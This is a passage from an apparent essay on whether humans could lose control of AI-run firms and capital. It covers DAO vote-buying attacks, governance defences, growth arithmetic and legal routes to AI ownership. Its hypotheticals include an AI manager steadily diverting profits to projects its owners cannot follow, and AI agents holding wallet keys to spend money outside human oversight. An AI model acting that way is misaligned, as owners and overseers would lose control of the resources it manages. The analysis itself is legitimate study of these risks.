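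The attacker at Term Finance, a lending service, needed much less. In August 2026 someone spent about $951 on tokens, won control of the votes and drained roughly $8.5 million. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) notes that the code had no bug. Most of the loss was in ether, the Ethereum blockchain's main currency, according to Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback*. Similar thefts took place earlier and later that year. Antipov (2026), in *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO*, attributes the theft of $20 million from BonkDAO to bought votes, and EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) describes a theft of about $1 million at Hifi Finance.

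Nobody could take over a listed company so cheaply, because a majority of its shares costs roughly half of what the company is worth, and directors who gave its assets to the buyer would face lawsuits. At Term, the tokens were worth far less than the money they controlled. An automated firm could have the same weakness if a small class of votes controlled its AI manager's instructions and the software carried out any majority decision immediately.

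DAOs have found defences, but each has a drawback. In Pahari and colleagues' study, none of the DAOs that lock up voters' tokens has suffered an attack by someone buying votes. But locking also handed the votes to intermediaries at Curve, Angle and Balancer. A high quorum protects against surprise votes but can stop a project from deciding anything. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that Abracadabra, which had once held over $6 billion, approved its own closure in October 2026 only on a second vote. Before that vote, it cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, which were worth about $26,000.

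Beanstalk responded by giving several people joint control of a wallet, in effect creating a small board, so that code alone could no longer carry out a vote. DAOs therefore support the critics' claim that strong formal rights don't give passive owners control. But other humans gained that control, which fits Davidson's forecast better than that of Kulveit and colleagues.

### Losing control and losing ownership

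Human owners could lose control of automated firms while keeping all their shares. Suppose 1,000 people together own all of a shipping company run by an AI manager. Each year the manager spends more of the profits on computing for projects the owners can't understand. Because dividends are good, the owners' AI stewards recommend approving the spending, and the owners agree. After 50 years of this, the owners no longer make any decisions about the company, although they still own all of it.

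They could also lose their share of the economy while keeping perfect control of what they own. Suppose humans own 99% of all capital and the other 1% is outside human ownership. Human capital grows 15% a year after its owners' spending, and the rest grows 20%. The two are equal when

$$99 \times \left(\frac{1.15}{1.20}\right)^t = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.20/1.15)} \approx 108 \text{ years}$$

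By then human-owned capital would be about 3.6 million times its original size. Its owners would be extremely rich, but from that year on they would be minority owners.

These growth rates are invented, and the result depends on the gap between them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that there would be no gap, because everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, earn the same return and keep the same share. Equal returns alone would not preserve people's share, though, because people also spend. If all capital earned 20% and humans spent a quarter of their return, their capital would grow at the 15% in the example. If they spent only a twentieth, it would grow at 19% and their lead would last about 549 years. Governments could also remove the gap through taxes. Davidson suggests taxing AI systems' income at more than 50%. A tax of exactly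 50% would cut their growth from 20% to 10%, so the human lead would widen.

The same arithmetic applies between humans, so even if AIs owned nothing, a family that spends little would slowly overtake in wealth one that spends a lot. Trammell therefore expects inequality to become extreme under full automation unless governments tax capital worldwide or the rich give away far more than they do now.

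### Which laws would have to change

Capital could grow outside human ownership only if something other than a human could own it. Today an AI system can't own property, and the law seeks to hold a person or company responsible for its actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves to lawmakers what should happen when no person or company is responsible for an agent, whether by design or because the agent keeps running after its owner is gone. A corporation also can't become independent of human owners by buying back all its shares, because Delaware forbids a company to vote its own stock.

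Lawmakers could allow firms to operate without human control by letting AI systems own property in their own names, or by recognising companies with no human at the top of the ownership chain, as Argentina's bill would. They could also do it less visibly through foundations, which have no owners. Some foundations are very large. One controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and another controls OpenAI. Humans run these foundations because the law or their charters require it. If a legislature allowed AI systems to fill all the seats on a foundation's board, no human would control its capital.

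Something close to AI ownership could arise without any new law. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might find it profitable to pay a successful AI manager a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. The owners would keep legal title and could withdraw this permission, though perhaps not from a manager they couldn't replace. On a blockchain, an AI agent wouldn't need permission, because whoever has a wallet's key can spend the money in it. An agent with a key could invest and spend for decades without any court recognising the money as its own, but if a thief took the money, the agent would have no right to sue to get it back.
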